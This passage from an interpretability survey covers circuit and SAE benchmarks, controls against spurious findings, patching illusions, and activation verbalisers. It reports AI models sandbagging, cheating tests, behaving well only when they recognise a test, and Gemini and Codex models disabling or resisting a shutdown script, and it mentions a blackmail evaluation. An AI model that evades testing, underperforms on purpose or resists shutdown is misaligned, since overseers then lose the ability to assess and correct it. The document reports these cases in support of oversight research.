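Activation patching measures the effect of each connection exactly, yet it did badly on Qwen and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits of whole components did poorly partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so these circuits reach each size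 limit after only a few components.

Three teams submitted eight circuit methods to a 2025 contest based on MIB. Some improved on earlier scores, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner. One team averaged the rankings of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients. The contest did not measure how much computation the methods needed.

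By September 2026 the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) led with an average score of 5.6, evidently on CPR. A circuit that matched the model exactly would score 1, so these circuits must favour the right answer far more strongly than the models do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared their method, JuntaLearner, with the leading method's published circuits on MIB's public test data. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, on the damage done by removing the circuit, and on how well that damage was confined to the target task.

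JuntaLearner scores heads in groups, which matters when one head can stand in for another. In the Mary and John circuit, the backup heads scored higher than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14) when the researchers patched components without controlling for such substitutions. When they held the other components at their original values to prevent compensation, the name movers scored higher (1.16 against 0.60).

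An improvement that takes less compute is to correct attribution patching for the curvature that a plain gradient doesn't capture. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), this correction beat both plain attribution patching and integrated gradients on CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

### Finding one intermediate value

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate value. For example, a person adding 17 + 25 carries a 1 to get 42, but has nothing to carry when adding 30 + 47. If a set of directions in the model's activations holds the carried digit, replacing the values along those directions in the first sum with those from the second should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

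Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the strongest of the original methods. It trains a set of directions so that swapping activations along them gives the predicted answers. The benchmark compares DAS with methods that choose from ready-made units, such as SAE features or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). The figures are averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

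| Method | Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | Carried digit (addition) | Country of a city (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 54 | 58 |
| Chosen dimensions of the activation | 66 | 47 | 53 |
| Chosen SAE features | 58 | 38 | 50 |
| Chosen principal components | 53 | 37 | 48 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 35 | 47 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step (2025) | – | 53 | 70 |
| DAS with an extra network (2025) | 81 | – | 70 |

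The last column comes from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A swap that moves Paris to another country should change the model's answer about its country but not about its language. In MIB's version, half of the questions concern the attribute being changed. Swapping the whole activation changes everything about the city, so it fails on the other half. *RAVEL* (2024) compares five families of methods on Llama-2 7B, and a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once also did best there.

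DAS and probes learn their directions from examples of the value in question, so their lead over SAE features doesn't measure how well SAEs suggest new hypotheses. But SAE features also did worse than the ordinary dimensions of the activation, which is stronger evidence against SAEs because the researchers selected features and dimensions in the same way.

DAS takes a lot of compute if the researcher doesn't know where to look, because it may have to train and test directions at many places in the network (*PLOT*, 2026). The newer nonlinear versions, if flexible enough, can find a value that the model doesn't represent, much as a large probe can memorise random tags. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for further checks on the gains from these versions.

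A low score may also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. Every method did badly on the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry digits at all.

Small score differences in this track are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) repeated one of its tests three times, the results varied by 0.9 points either way, and most published scores, including that paper's, come from single runs. The paper also includes a random set of directions of the same size as a minimum baseline.

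### SAEBench and the reliability of its measures

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs with one another. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the benchmark relies on indirect measures, such as how well a few SAE features can classify text or how well a language model can use a description of a feature to predict when it will be active.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each measure five times on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see how much the score changes by chance. That variation determines how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them.

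| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing an attribute in RAVEL | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one class but not others (50 features) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the measure in the last row, two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score. When Chanin removed 500 features instead, scores on the last two measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

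Even the better measures are poor at telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and only seven of 34 measures detected differences between the variants beyond chance. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Rankings by different measures agreed moderately for SAEs of very different designs (average correlation 0.44) but hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08), so which variant came out best depended largely on the measure used.

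Artificial data offer a firmer check, because the researcher chooses the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features that overlap and depend on one another, as features in a language model probably do. One SAE design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap without learning the true features, so good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found them. Every feature in the artificial data is a direction, which may not be true of real models. An SAE that succeeds on these data may therefore still fail on a real model, though one that fails on them is unlikely to work there.

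### Networks with known circuits

*InterpBench* (2024) applies the same idea to circuits. It compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, then trains a second transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural-looking weights. The benchmark contains 85 such networks, plus one trained to follow a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Researchers can count the true connections that a method misses and the false ones it adds.

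Yin and colleagues found that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors of CircuitLasso and the two attribution-patching methods they compared. Each method wrongly added fewer than one connection per circuit on average. So on networks like these, a connection that a method reports is probably real, but the method may have missed others.

These networks are small, perform simple tasks, and are hard to make. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs, only eight of the resulting networks passed its checks. According to the paper, there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer, so these artificial networks remain the only direct test of accuracy.

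MIB's results suggest that rankings of methods on artificial networks don't carry over well to models like Llama. Information flow routes, a method that links components whose vectors are similar, scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as integrated gradients over inputs. But it did slightly worse than a random ranking when tested on Llama with the harder science questions.

### Does a high rank predict usefulness?

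Benchmarks are most reliable when several of them agree. When researchers already know the property they want to find, directions trained on examples beat SAE features on MIB and AxBench, and ordinary probes did at least as well as SAE features in the 2025 classification tests. These tests use different models, tasks and measures, so the result will probably hold for a new question of the same kind. Benchmarks are also good for ruling out weak methods. On MIB, the best methods beat a random ranking by many times more than they beat each other.

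Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach goes further and makes success on well-chosen practical tasks the main test of a method, because internal measures such as reconstruction have been poor guides. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that a method can succeed on a practical task for reasons that won't apply elsewhere. Success is informative about a new problem only if the test rules out other explanations for it that wouldn't hold on the new problem. The objection is sound, but it applies at least as much to scores like reconstruction and circuit recovery, which are further from any practical use.

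Several results from 2026 show that a good score can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, checking which circuit in each pair more often gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. The usual faithfulness score, which compares output probabilities, ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. That is better than chance, but still a serious error rate when choosing one circuit.

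How often the score chose wrongly depended heavily on the ablation method. For a task about completing years, Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing a published one and compared them in pairs. The score chose the wrong circuit in 4% of pairs when ablated values were replaced with resampled ones, and in 53% when they were replaced with zeros. Their check on new prompts also used resampled values, so the comparison probably favours resampling somewhat.

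A high score may also hold only for cases the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used mean ablation to test circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The circuits agreed with the model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. On one of MIB's science tasks, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80% of Gemma's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

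Part of the gap arises because models are often nearly undecided when they make mistakes, so a small disturbance changes the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, several of the gaps on the science tasks shrank, but the gaps on the Mary and John task remained. Someone who wants to know why a model fails should therefore test a circuit on the model's failures. MIB's track for intermediate values can't be used for this, because it leaves out every prompt that the model answers wrongly.

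A method's usefulness also depends on who or what uses it. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tried to discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models. Some tools produced informative results when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent, which used them too little, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. How the researchers had trained the models also mattered. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from demonstrations.

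People may not find the best-scoring explanations most helpful either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found no positive link between standard quality measures for Shapley explanations and how clear analysts found the explanations or how confident they felt. Analysts were less confident with explanations that named fewer inputs, which designers usually consider easier to follow. Confident analysts aren't necessarily right, but these results weaken the case for using such measures instead of testing explanations on people.

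Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by running a small trial on their own model. The trial should include a case with a known answer, a random set of equal size and the simplest method that might work. If the question is about errors or rare behaviour, the trial should also include examples of those. When two methods do about equally well, the resources they require are a better basis for choosing than a difference of 0.01 on a leaderboard.

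## How can a researcher tell a real finding from an artefact?

A method can do well on benchmarks and still return a finding that has little to do with what the network learned. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that similar mistakes are common in interpretability research.

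### What a random network can appear to know

The paper's example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether principal components of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Some did at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 of every 1,000 tests pass at that level by chance, so correcting for the number of tests would deal with these results. A probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing. That result is harder to dismiss because even random layers preserve some information about which words they received, and the words reveal the sentiment.

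Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. The paper proposes running the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculating

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least } T}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the score on the trained network. With 20 copies, none of which reach $T$, the result is $1/21$, or 0.048.

Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The researchers also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test of place names on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The same comparison would be needed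 to show how much Llama-2's layers contributed to the 88% to 91% reported for that model.

The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, as in the sanity checks for saliency maps. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the layers tests whether the layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could do as well by fitting noise, and control tasks have a similar purpose.

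### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, calculated from limited data and tested against stated alternatives. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to score its answers. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

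where $q$ is a question such as "What would the output be without this head?" and $D$ measures how far apart the answers are. For a circuit, $e$ is a subset of connections. For a probe, it is usually a linear function of the activations.

Four things can go wrong:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is imprecise | A new sample of prompts gives a different circuit | Repeat the analysis and report the range |
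| No allowed explanation fits well | A linear probe for a property that the network represents nonlinearly | Report the error that remains |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Two circuits reproduce the same outputs | Ask further questions of the network, or report both |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property | Measure what the claim is about |

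The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. It also acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A result can pass it and still have any of several problems described below.

### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to find

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions, with either the weights from before training, newly drawn weights, or new weights combined with the trained token vectors. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

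A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on the text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge which marked tokens had really activated the feature. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

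The explanation is probably that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, which an SAE can find. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", both for tennis coaches and for Asics shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe but involves no understanding of the text. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

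$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the control had it too. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues accordingly don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that average description scores can't show that they do.

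Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version froze the features' directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's weights at theirs. A third let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
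|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with limited movement did especially well, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a learned part of length 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned part that large could easily capture something real. The results are still strong evidence that a good score on these measures doesn't prove an SAE found the model's own features.

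Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Findings about rare features, which may include those of most interest for safety, therefore need the most checking.

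### Patching that opens an unused route

An intervention on the trained network can also mislead. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the part of an activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three neurons:

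$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero, and the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value from the input 5 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron and writes part of it to the dormant one. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if $v$ carried the input.

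The same effect can occur in real MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which name comes first in the Mary and John task. They then removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, and did the same for a direction in the residual stream.

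| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, which would be strange if the MLP carried the information about position. Makelov and colleagues suggest that weight edits can also work through dormant pathways, which would help explain why ROME succeeds at layers where causal tracing shows no sign of the fact.

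Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and show that a genuine direction can fail the test. In the three-neuron example, patching the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which includes combinations of neurons whose effects cancel out, reduces the patched output to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a related experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may only force one particular answer.

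The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a sufficient test. It addresses the whole-MLP result less fully, and that result is hard to reconcile with a real signal in the MLP unless opposite effects there cancel. Both groups locate the information in the residual stream, where they each found a direction, at the same layer, that changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases.

### Several explanations for one network

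More than one explanation of the same behaviour can score perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. Each of these had 536 consistent interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron.

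They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so language models may have less spare capacity for alternative interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They counted circuits as different even if only one connection separated them, so these totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat.

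Choosing the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's outputs doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only one of these neurons, with the other set to zero, reproduces the network's output for every input. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

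Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. But a researcher who relied on the circuit with only $A$ to switch off the behaviour in the last example would fail, because removing $A$ would change nothing.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, proved that data can determine at least one internal quantity. They treat the layers as steps in time and fit a matrix that predicts a transformed version of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how patterns grow or shrink between layers, don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and quadrupling the sample halves the error in estimating them. However, people can't read the eigenvalues as an explanation, and the corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting the effects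 of ablations in the Mary and John task.

### How scoring a circuit changes it

Replacing the values outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they wouldn't normally get. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion and offer it as a reason why faithfulness scores are sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits. They selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the full model's original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. Because they selected both the cases and the signals, this shows that distortion contributes to such errors but not how common distortion is.

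The errors don't depend on a faulty search method either. Geng and colleagues edited published circuits and found that the worse circuit could score higher even after a single swap of components. The table shows how often this happened when they compared a published circuit with an altered one of the same size.

| Task | Resampled values | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
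| Completing years | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

Resampling was the most reliable method across these two tasks, though the final test on new prompts also used resampling. Resampling would also rule out the circuit with only $A$ in the earlier example. If $X$ is 0 and the replacement for $B$ comes from an input of 1, that circuit outputs 1, while the network outputs 0.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

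Each of these false findings depends on an assumption that is easy to leave unstated. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known interpretability papers. Six discussed some of the assumptions behind their causal claims, but none had a section on them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as evidence of a cause without separating the two, and three partly did so. None included a test that could have disproved its causal claim.

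A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what the main texts contain. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, though one person did the coding and the authors chose the papers deliberately. Even so, the recommendation is sensible and takes little effort to follow. A paper should say whether its claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false.

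The table adapts Lin and Liu's list and adds rows for attribution and editing.

| Method | Main assumption behind a claim about mechanism | A sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The baseline really represents missing input | Another reasonable baseline changes the ranking |
| Probing | The network uses the information that the probe reads | Removing the information leaves behaviour unchanged |
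| SAEs | The learned features are the network's own | An SAE of another size or seed lacks the feature |
| Activation patching | The patch doesn't open a dormant route | Patching the whole component has no effect |
| Circuit analysis | The circuit includes every route to the behaviour | The behaviour survives without the circuit |
| DAS | The search finds a variable and doesn't create one | The direction fails on new prompts |
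| Steering and editing | The place that changes a behaviour is where it arises | An edit elsewhere works equally well |

### Four checks

| Check | What to do | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random-network control | Apply the whole method to copies of the network with random layers | The result comes from the input or the method, not from training |
| Matched random components | Replace the chosen heads, directions or features with random ones of the same number and type | Any selection of that size would do about as well |
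| Held-out prompts | Test on new wordings, names and answers | The result fits only the examples used to find it |
| Second method | Use one that relies on a different assumption | Dormant routes, missed backup routes and effects of one replacement value |

When a random network is used as a control for a circuit, the logit difference for the right name is a poor measure, because a copy of GPT-2 with random weights has not learned to favour "Mary". The researcher should instead measure how closely the circuit reproduces the random network's own outputs. If small circuits match the random network as closely as they match the trained one, high faithfulness is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

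Held-out prompts and random components are usually the checks that take the least compute, because they need only extra runs of the model. Random controls for SAEs take more, since each requires training another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each of theirs. Someone using a released SAE can at least compare the chosen features with random features from the same dictionary.

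The second method should be able to fail in a different way from the first. Two gradient-based methods may agree because both miss a component whose gradient is flat. Li and Subramani found that the choice of method can shape a circuit more than the task does. For a direction found by DAS, a good second test is to patch the whole component. A circuit found by ablating components one at a time needs a test that ablates them together. Repeating the original method with a new seed is a useful measure of stability, but it doesn't replace a second method, because an SAE could find a feature for the word "trainers" in a random network every time.

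If several explanations pass, the researcher should report all of them and claim only what they have in common.

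## When is looking inside better than studying outputs?

Most of the methods covered so far need access to a model's activations or weights. Before choosing among them, researchers should consider whether they can answer their question by studying the model's outputs. With a language model, they can change the prompt, ask follow-up questions, or read the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. These black-box methods are quick to try, and most of them work on models whose weights are secret.

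### Problems that outputs reveal

If people can easily provoke an unwanted behaviour and recognise it, ordinary training will usually correct it better than an interpretability method. Suppose a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. A developer can write prompts that contain mistakes, score the answers, and train the model to get higher scores. A steering vector would need similar examples but would use them only to set one direction, while training can adjust every weight. Training also doesn't require anyone to know which part of the network caused the problem.

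Studying outputs only works if the developer can tell good outputs from bad ones. A model might write code that cheats its tests too subtly for reviewers to notice, even though its activations distinguish cheating from an honest solution. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is similarly hard to detect, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or held back. Clever questioning may produce a confession, but the confession could be false. Nobody can directly check a model's statement that it has a secret goal the way they could test its instructions for picking a lock.

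The developer also needs suitable inputs. Suppose every X-ray showing pneumonia in a training set comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another. A network that recognises only the hospital gets a perfect score, so no measurement of its outputs on these images can expose the problem. The simplest solution would be to collect images of both kinds from both hospitals. If that is impossible, a researcher can look inside the network for signs that it relies on the hospital and remove that reliance.

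A model that recognises tests causes both problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, describes a case at Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. More convincing tests were hard to produce, partly because the model could detect text written by a language model. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector might itself have caused some of that behaviour, for instance if the vector also encoded other concepts related to misalignment. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but recommends checking for it.

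The same post describes a puzzle that needed no white-box method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by instructions to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after such an instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

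### From activations to words

Probes return numbers, and SAE features need labels before anyone can read them. Other white-box methods translate an activation into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, h^{\ell}$$

$h^{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores. Suppose $h^{\ell} = (2, 1)$ and the matrix's rows for "Seattle" and "Paris" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The scores are 2 and 1, which softmax converts into probabilities of 73% and 27%.

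Earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. If the activation is $(0, 1)$, the logit lens decodes it as "Paris". But if the later layers usually turn that direction into $(3, 0)$, the activation will usually lead to "Seattle". The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, calculates the translation from the network itself. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how strongly each later value responds to a small change in each earlier one, and the lens averages these matrices over many token positions. Anthropic used this work to argue that Claude has an internal "workspace" for thoughts that don't appear in its output.

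Some positions give very noisy gradients, which distort the average. The J++ lens, from October 2026, groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

Lenses produce lists of single tokens, which can't express a thought such as "the user is probably a native speaker of Russian". Patchscopes gets whole phrases by copying an activation into a separate prompt and having the model describe it. This needs no further training, but training a model to describe activations makes it considerably better at it.

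*LatentQA* (2024) trains a decoder, a language model that answers questions about activations, on conversations where the answer is already known. For example, if an instruction tells a model to discuss quantum mechanics, researchers can save activations from the conversation and train the decoder to answer "quantum mechanics" when asked about the topic. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider range of data and to activations from different layers. These decoders can answer questions about fine-tuned models whose activations they never saw in training, but they can also answer without any evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vague answers among their faults, and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens at once.

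### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may simply guess yes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training without questions. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

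1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation as $\hat{h}$.
3. Training updates both models to reduce the average value of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

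The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{average squared error when always guessing the mean activation}}$$

The reconstruction error doesn't reward text for being readable or true. In some early runs, reconstruction improved while the text turned into gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty helps keep the text readable.

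Anthropic used these autoencoders while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user's English as a translation. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The outputs alone would have shown the language switch but given little reason to look for such errors.

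### How to check a verbal explanation

A verbaliser's explanation can be fluent but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many specific statements about the input were false, and that longer training didn't make false statements less frequent. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these statements against the original text, but they have no equivalent record of the model's reasoning, so a low error rate on facts about the input wouldn't guarantee accuracy about that reasoning.

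The reconstructor provides a partial check on the explanations. If deleting a statement makes the reconstruction worse, the statement probably carried information from the activation. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. The researchers also tested whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

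Interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. Steering changed the model's rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

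Another test rules this out. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations did mention it. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steering with the difference produced many more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit named no particular number, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using.

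When no intervention is available, the researcher can change the situation and check whether the explanations change as expected. In tests of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them treated the situation as a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In all 11 evaluations where they made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

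These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, because it sampled only 50 tokens from a long answer.

One way to check any of these tools is to give another language model the original text and ask it the same questions. A verbaliser can do well by reconstructing the text from the activation and answering from that, without finding anything that a reader of the text couldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a model with the full text would score highly on all their standard tests, so those scores don't show that looking inside was necessary. A follow-up question such as "Was that a test?" might also reveal that the model suspected one, but the researchers object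 that the model might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### Audits with a known answer

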